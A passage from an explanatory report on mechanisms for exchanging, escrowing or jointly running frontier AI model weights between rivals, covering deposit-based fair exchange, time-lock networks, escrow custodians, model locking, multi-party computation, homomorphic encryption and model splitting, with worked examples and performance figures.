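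### Making a deserter pay

Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, use money instead of a referee. Suppose each party holds half of a key, and the software that controls the deposits can recognise the genuine halves. Party A puts down a deposit that B can claim by publishing both halves before a deadline. B then puts down an equal deposit that A can claim by publishing A's half before an earlier deadline. A publishes its half and collects B's deposit. B now knows the whole key but has to publish its own half to collect A's deposit, which would leave neither party with a gain or loss of money. If B does not publish, A gets its own deposit back and keeps B's. If A never publishes, both deposits are returned and neither party learns the other's half.

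B can still take the key and leave A without it, so the scheme works only if the deposit is worth more to B than sole access to the model. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, object that there may be no practical penalty large enough to deter a party that values exclusive knowledge very highly, and that the result may be impossible to value. They raise the same objection to gradual release, since a party that badly wants to be first will pay for a lot of computing.

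A party close to a decisive strategic advantage is an extreme case, because it would be weighing the deposit against power over its rivals. Deposits could work better between companies that can roughly estimate how much their models differ in value and that expect to stay in business under the same courts.

### A notice board that everyone can read

Choudhuri and colleagues also found a way to make a cheat share the result in the act of reading it. Their protocol, published in 2017, relies on a public bulletin board that gives anyone who posts a message a proof of posting. Nobody can forge these proofs or erase what is on the board. With two parties it works as follows:

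1. Each party picks a random number, or token, and keeps it secret. Using multi-party computation, the parties jointly calculate a result without showing each other their inputs, and receive it in encrypted form. If somebody quits at this stage, nobody can read the result.
2. The parties send each other their tokens. A cheat can take the other party's token and send nothing back.
3. To decrypt the result, the cheat needs proof that both tokens have appeared on the board within an agreed period. It has to post them to get that proof, and the honest party can then read them and decrypt its own copy.

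An honest party that has sent its token must keep watching the board until the period ends, because a cheating party may wait until the last moment to post. If the period passes without a valid post, nobody gets the result. The method works for any joint calculation, so the result could be the key to a model.

Witness encryption can enforce the rule that only a proof of posting unlocks the result. It locks a message so that only someone with a particular kind of proof can open it. Choudhuri and colleagues regarded this version as a demonstration that the idea could work, because the known ways of building witness encryption were very inefficient. They also implemented a version in which an enclave, a sealed part of each party's processor, checks the proof and then decrypts the result. Paul and Shrivastava (2020), in *Efficient and Fair Multiparty Protocols using Blockchain and Trusted Hardware*,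 call this work the first to guarantee, without financial or computational penalties, that everyone or no one learns the result.

The protocol is consistent with the impossibility results because the parties trust the board. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest using Google's public log of website certificates or a blockchain. A government that could compel the log's operator to issue a proof and hide the post could read the result alone. Some blockchains spread this trust among many users. On others, an attacker with enough time and computing power could forge a proof, although the enclave can make this harder by accepting proofs only for a limited period. The hardware version would also fail if one party could read its own enclave, because that party could take the key without posting anything. But in these cases the protocol would lose only its fairness. The parties' inputs would stay private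 and the result would still be correct.

Another hardware design, which Choudhuri and colleagues describe for comparison, gives each enclave a trustworthy clock. If a cheat can learn the result in a certain time, the honest party can learn it in at most twice that time. But the cheat chooses that time and could stretch the gap to hours. A gap of a few hours might be harmless in a sale of data but might be quite long for an AI system that can mount cyberattacks.

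### Keys that arrive on schedule

A developer can also choose the opening date in advance and rely on an outside network to publish the key. One such network is drand, which companies, universities and other organisations have run together since 2019. It mainly produces random numbers that nobody can predict or rig. The members hold shares of a signing key. At regular intervals, which can be as short as a few seconds, a quorum of them signs the current round number and publishes the signature.

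Anyone can use the network's public key to encrypt a file to a future round. The signature for that round also serves as the decryption key. On the chosen day everyone downloads the same short signature, and a party with a hundred times the computing power gets it no sooner than the others. The opening date is much more exact than it could be with LCS35, and nobody has to spend years squaring numbers to recover the key.

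Such a network could help with the commitment problem. A developer that is still vulnerable could give its rivals an encrypted copy of its model that they can open in six months. If the developer has pulled ahead by then, it cannot take back the promise unless it can control the network. But it has the unencrypted weights the whole time, so the date only limits its head start with that model.

As with any split key, a quorum could collude to open the file early, and nobody could open it if too many members left. Here the parties also have to accept members and a threshold that others chose for another purpose, and several members might be in the same country or subject to pressure from the same government.

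An automatic release also goes ahead even when it shouldn't. The developer might discover in the fifth month that the model gives useful help with biological weapons, and the file would still open in the sixth, for every party and for any thief who had copied it. A custodian could take the discovery into account, but then the parties would depend on the custodian's judgement.

If two rivals want to swap models, scheduled release does not remove the problem of who goes first. They can encrypt both files so that they unlock on the same date, but they still have to hand the files over. The party that receives its rival's file first can withhold its own and wait for the date.

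### Checking what is in the file

None of these methods solves the edit problem. A developer could follow every step of the exchange and still hand over a weaker model than it promised.

Pagnia and colleagues call checking the items an important but often neglected part of fair exchange. Digital money and signatures are easy to check. For a widely used program, the recipient can calculate a short fingerprint of the file and compare it with a trusted published one. An unreleased model has no such reference, because only its developer knows what the fingerprint should be. Pagnia and colleagues add that a promise like "high performance" is too vague to check formally, and much of what a government would want to know about a model is similarly vague.

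A referee could open the file and test it before the exchange, but either party could exploit the tests. If the recipient writes them, the test program could secretly send the file to the recipient and then report a failure. Pagnia and colleagues suggest running the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks forbidden actions. If the owner sees the tests beforehand, it can tailor the file to pass. In their example, a buyer checks a text on some subject for keywords, and the seller can pass by stringing the keywords together. Similarly, a developer that knew the test questions could train a weak model to answer them.

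The parties could also have one referee test the model and another exchange the keys. The tester would have to run the model, so it would need either readable weights or hardware that kept them hidden. Without a test, the recipients of a time-locked file would not find out what was in it until the opening date, perhaps months after they had given the developer what it asked for in return.

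## Leaving the weights with a third party

Rivals who want a model tested before they make concessions for it can give a readable copy to a third party they both accept. This is called escrow. The custodian runs the model, compares it with what the developer promised, and keeps it until the agreed conditions hold. Unlike a timer, the custodian can use judgement, but the parties have to trust it the whole time, whereas a referee steps in only when an exchange goes wrong.

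### How escrow works in the software trade

Many companies depend on software from a small supplier that might go out of business. The supplier normally sells them only the finished program and keeps the source code, the instructions a programmer would need to repair or update it. With escrow, the supplier leaves the source code with an agent:

1. The supplier deposits the source code and anything else a programmer would need to turn it into a working program.
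2. The agent checks the deposit.
3. The agent keeps it safe, and the supplier sends updates as the live product changes.
4. A trigger named in the contract occurs, such as the supplier's insolvency, and the customer asks for the deposit.
5. The agent confirms the trigger and releases the material.

A customer may discover that the deposit is old or incomplete only after the people who could have fixed it have gone. *What is Software Escrow*, a page by the escrow agent Escode, therefore describes regular updates that keep the deposit matching the live version, along with a list of outside components the program relies on. The agent also checks that the code is complete, is free of malware, and builds into a working application.

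Some escrow agents now offer escrow for AI. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI Escrow*, the contract has to cover model weights, training data and prompt libraries, which ordinary escrow agreements don't usually mention. Codekeeper's *AI Escrow* describes a monthly check that records which of the agreed parts are present. Rebuilding the system from those parts is a separate, higher-tier service, and only a rebuild would show that the files work together. Escode and Codekeeper both sell the checks they recommend, so their pages are useful for learning what can go wrong but less reliable on how often it happens.

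An insolvent software supplier loses little when an escrow agent releases its code, but a leading AI developer would have to give up its weights just when it had pulled ahead of its rivals and the weights were worth most to it. It would therefore have reason to send updates late, leave something out of the deposit, or dispute whether the conditions for release had been met. A custodian could catch some of this by comparing the deposit with the developer's public product, but it would miss a better model that the developer had never released.

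Commercial escrow also relies on courts. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a contract template for New York, has sections on release disputes and on the part of US bankruptcy law that lets customers keep using technology licensed from a bankrupt supplier. Two governments arguing over a model may have no court that both would obey.

### Locking the weights during training

With ordinary escrow, the developer still has its own readable copy of the model. Model locking would encrypt the weights earlier, during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one part of a system for pausing dangerous AI training worldwide. A secure processor would control all data entering or leaving each AI chip and encrypt any weights that left the chip. Researchers could still train and test the model on these chips, but to deploy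 it elsewhere or give it to somebody else, they would need a key from an outside body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. That body could divide the key so that several parties had to approve.

Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the locking technology is one to five years away. Chipmakers would have to redesign their chips, and governments would have to require developers to use the new chips for large or risky training runs. Inspectors could visit training centres to confirm that the locks were in use. If a locked model appeared in public without approval, everyone would know that the developer or a thief had bypassed the locks.

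On its own, model locking gives the outside body a veto over deployment. It would not stop the developer from misusing the model inside its own facilities, so Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend combining it with limits on training. Internal misuse is a serious problem for a rival worried about a head start, because a developer can use a powerful model to speed up its own research without deploying it. The outside body also could not give the rival access unless it held a copy of the encrypted file as well as the key, or the chips also enforced a rule that the developer share a model before deploying it.

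### A deposit the leader would lose

Patell and Guest use escrow for another purpose. In their version, the United States would deposit something valuable, which it would forfeit if it used powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. The deposit doesn't have to be a model, and the rivals don't have to receive it.

A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it, and Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost. A government could spend money on a show of goodwill now, or commit itself to spending later. Neither would help much here, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. A government that secretly meant to dominate its rivals would also pay, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. A government could also stake its reputation, but voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other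 countries may no longer be able to punish them.

Escrow is a reducible cost, the remaining kind, which the government pays upfront and can later recover. Patell and Guest take the term from the political scientist Quek, whose example is a state that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight. The shelters cost money immediately but reduce the state's losses if war comes. With escrow, the government recovers its money by showing restraint instead of by fighting.

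Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive government:

| What the government has already done | Result if it dominates its rivals | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Spent 60 on a show of goodwill | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 |
| Put 60 in escrow | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 |
| Put 40 in escrow | 50 − 40 = 10 | 0 |

In Patell and Guest's model, escrow can restrain an aggressive government if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from domination. Only the deposit of 60 is large enough to make holding back the better choice. Restrained and aggressive governments would both make such a deposit, so rivals could not infer a government's intentions from it, but they could still rely on the incentive it creates to hold back.

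A deposit that restrains one government may be too small to restrain a more aggressive successor. In an appendix on changes in a government's intentions, Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival would accept, and their reasoning also applies to escrow. If the rival would lose *c* from a preventive war and *V* from being dominated, it will hold off only while it puts the chance of a harmful change at *c*/*V* or less. In the earlier example, where the lagging party lost 15 by striking and 30 by waiting, it would accept a chance of up to one half. If it would lose ten times as much from domination as from war, it would accept a chance of at most one in ten.

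Patell and Guest see three practical difficulties. One is that the custodian has to return the deposit at some point, and if the contract sets a date or a level of AI progress, an aggressive government can wait until it has its property back and then attack. They suggest depositing something the owner can keep using. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country that it has little control over, and train and run models on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country might be able to seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the custodian could wait to return the deposit until long after the United States reached an agreed level of AI, which would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up.

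The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A deposit large enough to deter domination may be politically impossible, and like any other penalty, it would matter less to a country that AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest speculate that countries could deposit things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or add to the deposit as the economy grows.

Finally, a government with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. The custodian could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival. The government would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

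Patell and Guest consider escrow speculative and far outside normal national security policy. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should.

Chips make better collateral than weights, because a developer loses nothing if the custodian destroys one of several copies of its model. But when chips are held abroad, the host might be able to steal the weights of any model running on them, unless the hardware prevents it.

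Other recent proposals also focus on chips. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China cooperate to slow AI development. Its Plan A would centralise computing power in particular countries outside the agreement, under military watch. *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a post about part of *AI 2040*, considers this useful but perhaps not plausible. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, recommends preparing to control computing power if the deal collapses ("mutually assured compute destruction") and considers collapse a bigger danger than secret projects. None of these measures would give a lagging party a copy of anyone's weights.

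### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has run a reserve of this kind since 2019. It owns a stock of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for most reactor fuel, which is about enough to fill one large power reactor. The stock is kept at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The money came from donors including the United States, the European Union, several other governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group backed by foundations.

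The bank is meant to reassure countries that buy their fuel abroad that a political dispute with a supplier would not shut down their reactors. They then have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. A country can ask for uranium if its supply has been interrupted and it cannot get any on the market or through another government. It must also have an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material, with no unresolved questions about its compliance. The IAEA's director general applies these conditions, and the country pays the market price so that the agency can refill the bank.

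The IAEA could settle the terms years before anyone needed them because nobody was giving up an advantage. The donors were paying for reactor fuel, which several companies already sold, whereas a developer with the world's best model would be depositing the source of its lead. A mistake by the IAEA would also have limited effects, since a reactor uses up its fuel in a few years, but a country that received a model could run and copy it indefinitely.

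Even a willing recipient would depend on others. The bank holds uranium as a chemical compound, which a manufacturer must turn into fuel rods before a reactor can use it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also made transit arrangements with Russia and China. A custodian of AI weights could send them almost anywhere, but the recipient would still need chips to run them. Uranium has a clear advantage over a deposited model because a new design elsewhere doesn't make it obsolete within a year.

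### The dispute over government key escrow

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of it, and an investigator with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the police access and still have the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government turned to broader schemes in which companies or other third parties would keep the keys.

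Abelson and ten other specialists argued against these schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They said that a store of keys would tempt thieves and corrupt insiders, and that nobody knew how to run one securely and cheaply on the scale the government wanted. The system would have to serve huge numbers of users and many police forces, and answer requests within hours, day or night. It would also require people to preserve keys they could otherwise have destroyed after a conversation. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by a larger group that included several of the same people, made a similar case and added that other countries would demand the same access.

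One objection to escrow of encryption keys, that it stores many secrets in one place, applies strongly to AI. A custodian with the best models of several developers would be a more valuable target than any one of those developers. Scale is less of a problem for AI, because a custodian might hold only a few dozen models for a few parties and could take days to consider a release. Police wanted key escrow to give them access without the user's knowledge, whereas the parties to an AI escrow could watch every step.

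Dividing the secret between two agencies protects against a thief or a corrupt official in one of them, but does little against a government that controls both. China has built a national system with a similar division for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities and the State Information Center knows which agent goes with which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. The paper accepts that a state able to compel both agencies can identify the owner, and that splitting a cryptographic key has the same weakness if every holder is in one country. It argues that having two agencies at least makes the compulsion visible, because both would have a record of it.

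### Coercion, theft and capture

A custodian has to obey the laws of the country it is in. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic owned those models, but an independent American custodian instructed to release weights to China would have been just as vulnerable to such an order. Moving the weights to a small neutral country would avoid direct American or Chinese jurisdiction, though both governments could still threaten the country's trade or security.

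The custodian would also need protection against state-backed thieves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests how demanding this would be. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights would run only authorised software, on an isolated network inside a single facility. Such networks at different sites could not be connected directly. Only a limited amount of data could leave over the network. Anything larger would have to be carried out on encrypted physical media under guard, which is probably how the custodian would have to release a large model.

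The parties could make theft harder by giving the encrypted weights to one custodian and the key to another, since a thief would then have to steal from both. But neither custodian could test the model alone. To test it, they would have to bring the weights and the key together under the same heavy protection, and do so again whenever the developer sent an update.

A custodian that controls several leading models, or the chips needed to run them, could itself become a threat. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal posted on a forum in 2026, addresses this risk. It would put most of the computing power for advanced AI under an international organisation, in a few secure facilities. The organisation could stop a state's dangerous project by cutting off its access. States could act against the organisation through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by intervening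 alone. This might deter the organisation from seizing power, but it would also let each state disrupt everyone else's legitimate use, perhaps during a crisis that state had started.

### Disputed triggers and old deposits

Insolvency is usually easy to prove from court records. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had reached an agreed level of capability, or that a government had used AI to threaten a rival, and the party that stood to lose the deposit would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

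The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent such arguments from blocking a penalty. Patell and Guest describe how any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, after which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The automatic trigger had prevented a veto, but other governments still had to enforce the sanctions. A custodian that held the weights could send them without that help.

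A custodian could not take back weights it had released by mistake, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer might not know what the recipient did with them. A custodian that wrongly refused a release could still change its mind, so a cautious one would tend to wait when the evidence was unclear. While the custodian waited, the leader would keep its advantage and could build a better model.

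A long dispute could leave the deposit nearly worthless. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the general gap is six months to a year. If a developer stopped updating its deposit for that long, the recipient might get little more than it could have downloaded for free. Regular updates would prevent this, but they depend on the developer's cooperation, which is likely to end when the dispute begins.

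Even a current model is of limited use to a party without enough chips. A government that received the weights of a rival's best model but had only a tenth of the rival's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies, and it would have less capacity to train a successor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes instead that a partnership of states it calls "AI bridge powers" build its own frontier models.

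## Running a model that no single party holds

Thieves can steal readable weights from a custodian, and a government can order the custodian to hand them over. Splitting the decryption key among the parties removes the custodian, but once a quorum has decrypted the model, its members can copy the weights. Multi-party computation lets the parties run a model while its weights stay divided among them. Nobody assembles a readable copy, even while the model is running, and each answer requires the parties to cooperate.

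The model's owner splits every weight into random-looking shares and gives one set to each party. Anyone with a question splits it in the same way. The parties calculate with their shares, exchange messages when necessary, and finish with shares of the answer. They send these to the person who asked, who combines them to get the answer.

### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

The simplest shares are random numbers that add up to the secret. Unlike Shamir's shares, they are useless unless all of them are present. Suppose two parties hold the numbers *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 in this form, again keeping only remainders after division by 11:

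| Secret | Party 1's share | Party 2's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3 | 8 | 6 | 14, or 3 |
| *y* = 4 | 9 | 6 | 15, or 4 |

Party 1 learns nothing about *x* from its 8, because the other share could be any number from 0 to 10.

The parties can add the secrets, 3 and 4, without communicating. Each party adds its own shares modulo 11. Party 1 gets 17, which reduces to 6, and Party 2 gets 12, which reduces to 1. These two results are shares of the sum, since 6 + 1 = 7.

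Multiplication is harder. If each party multiplied its own shares, they would get 6 and 3, which add up to 9. The correct answer is 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The sum leaves out the products of one party's shares with the other's, and neither party can compute those alone.

In 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution that uses three extra numbers prepared in advance, now known as a Beaver triple. Two are random and the third is their product, and the parties hold all three only as shares. Here the triple is *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 10:

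| Secret | Party 1's share | Party 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 5 | 7 | 9 |
| *b* = 2 | 10 | 3 |
| *c* = 10 | 4 | 6 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x* and publishes the result. Party 1 publishes 1 and Party 2 publishes 8, so both know that *x* − *a* = 9.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. Party 1 publishes 10 and Party 2 publishes 3, so *y* − *b* = 13, or 2.
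3. Each party takes its share of *c*, adds 9 times its share of *b* and 2 times its share of *a*. Party 1 also adds 9 × 2. Party 1 ends up with 126, or 5, and Party 2 with 51, or 7.

The new shares add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, the right answer. The method works because *x* is *a* + 9 and *y* is *b* + 2, so their product is *ab* + 9*b* + 2*a* + 18, and the parties hold shares of the secret values *a*, *b* and *ab*.

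The published 9 reveals nothing about *x* as long as *a* is random and the parties use it only once. But anyone who knows that *a* is 5 can add it to 9 and get 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the value of *x*. The parties can produce triples jointly with slower cryptography, or get them from a dealer. A dealer that colluded with either party could read all the secret values.

### From arithmetic to a language model

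Current language models are transformers, which pass numbers through a stack of similar layers. Most of the arithmetic in each layer is multiplying large tables of numbers. The parties can do this with triples made of whole tables instead of single numbers, so multiplying two tables takes only one exchange of messages.

Addition and multiplication alone cannot exactly reproduce the nonlinear steps between these multiplications. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, which requires exponentials, a division and usually a search for the largest score. Even comparing two hidden numbers requires a separate procedure, often with several rounds of messages, because Party 1 cannot tell from its 8 whether the secret is 0 or 10. The procedure lets the parties find out which number is larger without learning either of them.

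Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running transformers on hidden data. Multiplying tables of numbers takes most of the time in an ordinary model, but they found that cryptography reverses this and makes the nonlinear steps the main burden. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a more even split for one family of systems. On BERT-base, a small language model, the nonlinear steps and the rounding that goes with them took 56% of the running time of SIGMA, a leading system from 2024. *FuseFSS* reduced that share to 42%. On a larger model, GPT-Neo, the same steps took about 47% of the time for SIGMA and 36% for *FuseFSS*.

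Many designers replace the awkward functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. Das and colleagues count 40 systems that approximate the original model and another 14 that modify it. A party comparing the shared model with what the developer promised would need to know what the designers changed. But the loss of quality can be very small. *FuseFSS* reports test scores within 0.6 points of the ordinary model's.

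### Parties that peek and parties that cheat

Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may send false messages. In the small example, Party 2 could report 8 instead of 7 at the end. Everyone would then read the answer as 2, and the basic method has no check that would reveal the false report.

Of the 62 systems, 55 protect only against semi-honest parties, and four protect against malicious ones. Semi-honest protection may be adequate for a hospital and a cloud company with a contract between them. Rival states would want protection against malicious parties, because they could gain from quietly corrupting each other's answers. A common method attaches a hidden check value to each number. A party that submits a false share cannot adjust the check value to match it without knowing a secret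 key.

Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mosformer* that the nonlinear steps are the main reason this protection has been so slow. Their three-party system ran up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier malicious-secure methods on a single transformer block. On BERT and GPT-2, both tiny by current standards, it ran as fast as or faster than several semi-honest systems once the preparation was done.

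Adding parties also increases the communication required. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "performance collapse" when earlier malicious-secure systems scale up to large models, partly because the communication for nonlinear steps grows with the square of the number of parties. Going from three parties to twelve would multiply that traffic by sixteen. In the paper's own design, it grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the same increase would multiply it by four.

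The right design also depends on how many parties might collude. Three-party designs are often faster because they assume an honest majority, meaning that at most one party misbehaves. If two collude, they can read everything. Other designs protect each party even if all the rest are dishonest, but they generally need more demanding cryptography, and any one party can stop the calculation. Two rivals need this second kind unless they can agree on a third party that will not collude with either.

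### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one machine do the whole calculation without the key, because adding or multiplying the encrypted numbers gives an encrypted version of the right result. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes how a group could use this to control a model together. An untrusted outsider would hold the encrypted model, and the parties would divide the decryption key among themselves. They could then use threshold decryption to read each answer without assembling the key.

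CKKS, the encryption scheme usually used for neural networks, allows only a limited number of multiplications before the machine has to refresh the encrypted numbers, a slow step called bootstrapping. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), a first version of the system needed 11,751 refreshes and 4,715 seconds to generate one token (a word or piece of a word) with the smallest GPT-2 model. Improvements cut this to 1,072 refreshes and 544 seconds. The system also chooses each token under encryption, so the user can go offline until the answer is finished. However, its approximations sometimes made it choose a different token from the ordinary model.

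Published speeds for homomorphic encryption can mislead rivals, because many systems encrypt only the question. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) protects a user's prompt from the server, but the server holds the weights unencrypted. Rivals who wanted to hide the weights from whoever ran the machine would have to encrypt them too. The large multiplications would then involve two encrypted tables instead of one, which would take more computation. And since the weights would be encrypted under the same divided key as the answers, a quorum could decrypt them at any time.

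### What it costs today

PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, brought private inference to a model with 7 billion parameters (essentially, weights). Several newer systems have run models of about the same size. The figures below for PUMA, SIGMA and BumbleBee come from Das and colleagues, and those for *Cachemir* (2026), which uses homomorphic encryption, come from that paper.

| System | Parameters | Who computes | Time per token or run | Data |
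|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | Three servers on a fast local network | 164 seconds for each token after the first | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7–13 billion | Two servers with graphics chips, plus a dealer | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of prepared keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | Two parties with ordinary processors | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
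| *FuseFSS* (2026) | 8 billion | Two servers with one graphics chip each | 10.6 seconds for a 64-token input, without preparation | 160 GB of prepared keys |
| *Cachemir* (2026) | 8 billion | One server with graphics chips | 97 seconds | No exchanges during the calculation |
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | 8 billion | One server with one H100 chip | 366 seconds for a 128-token input | No exchanges during the calculation |

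These results do not form a ranking. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The systems in the other pairs differed in what they kept secret, which parties had to be trusted, how closely they followed the original model, or which overheads were counted.

The 10.6-second run time in *FuseFSS*, for example, excludes the time to deliver 160 GB of keys, which a dealer prepares and the servers use up in one run. At one gigabyte per second, delivery would take 160 seconds, about fifteen times as long as the run.

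Putting the servers farther apart would slow the computation further. The two servers ran BERT-base in 1.1 seconds. *FuseFSS* projects 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower one with a round trip of four milliseconds. Those projections imply about 1,100 rounds of messages. If the servers were on different continents and a round trip took a fifth of a second, they would spend nearly four minutes waiting for messages, even though BERT-base is a very small model. Homomorphic encryption mostly avoids this problem because one machine does the computation.

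An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues project that private versions would be a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower. SIGMA would take about 115 seconds and exchange 58 GB of data per token, after the dealer had delivered 1.4 TB of keys. PUMA would take about 27 minutes per token, and BumbleBee more than two hours. NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption, would take under eight minutes per token if it handled 32 questions together, but about four hours per token if it handled only one.

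At 115 seconds per token, an answer of 500 tokens would take 16 hours. A few governments might accept that for an occasional, very important question. But they could hardly use the model for programming or research, where AI agents may generate millions of tokens. One million tokens would take more than three and a half years, while a rival with an ordinary copy would need about a day or less.

Since 2024, the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has had 13 billion parameters, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues do not count two larger examples. One encrypts only part of a 70-billion-parameter model. The other has 16.4 billion parameters but uses about 2.8 billion for each token.

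That second design, known as a mixture of experts, divides parts of the model into sections called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. A server that saw which experts were in use could learn something about the question. *SecMoE* (2026) hides which experts are used, and lets a model grow to 63 times its size while its running time grows only about fifteenfold. This narrows the gap for these models, but a fifteenfold increase over today's times is still severe.

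Nobody has shown that private training works at frontier scale. The survey by Das and colleagues covers only running finished models. In 2018, Martic and colleagues ruled out both multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption for training large networks, citing slowdowns of more than 24 times and more than 1,000 times, respectively, for each multiplication. The methods have improved a great deal since then, but a thousandfold slowdown would turn a three-month training run into one of 250 years. In practice, a developer would therefore train the model in the ordinary way and then divide it into shares, and could keep a readable copy.

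### Giving each party different layers

Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted something cheap enough to use during training as well. They proposed model splitting, in which each party holds different parts of the network in readable form. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest:

1. Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob.
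2. Bob completes the calculation and sees the model's answer.
3. During training, Bob compares the answer with the correct one, works out how his layers should change, and sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers.

The model cannot run unless both Alice and Bob take part, and it runs at nearly normal speed. But neither has any cryptographic protection against the other, so Bob could try to train a replacement for Alice's layer.

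Martic and colleagues called this the model completion problem. They assumed a strong attacker with the complete training data and everything in the model except the missing part, and asked how much retraining would restore the original performance. Their measure of hardness is a ratio:

hardness = (expected retraining needed to reach a given level) ÷ (original training needed to reach that level), using the fastest retraining method available.

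A hardness of 0 means that the attacker can restore the missing part with no training, and 1 means that restoring it takes as much training as a whole new model. If the original took 100,000 steps to reach its best performance and the attacker needs 40,000 to match it, the hardness is 0.4. Hardness can also be measured for partial recovery. At the 50% level, for instance, the attacker recovers half of the improvement that the original training achieved.

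The researchers trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. They also trained three agents by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow on Atari games, and IMPALA on tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. They then replaced one part of a trained network at a time with random numbers and trained it again. Their main methods were to retrain the whole network and to retrain only the replaced part.

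The appendix gives results for each layer. The table shows the range of median hardness across the parts they tested, taking the cheaper of the two main methods each time:

| Model | Full performance | 50% level |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | 0.11–0.66 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, without its stored experience | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
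| Rainbow, with its stored experience | 0.39–0.52 | 0.25–0.34 |
| IMPALA | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

Restoring full performance often took about 40% of the original training. An attacker who accepted lower performance could need much less training. At the 80% level, the hardness for ResNet50 was between 0.01 and 0.08.

The size of the missing part made little difference to how hard it was to restore. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 parameters and its second fully connected layer has nearly 17 million, but their median hardness was 0.39 and 0.41. Position mattered more for A3C, whose lowest layer was the hardest to restore. Giving each party the same number of weights would therefore not be enough to make the split fair.

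Rainbow's stored experience was a record of its previous million moves. An attacker with that record could restore either of two layers with 39% of the original training. Without it, restoring either layer took 70%, because the damaged agent had to explore the games again to find useful examples. A party that had logged a shared model's behaviour might have a similar advantage.

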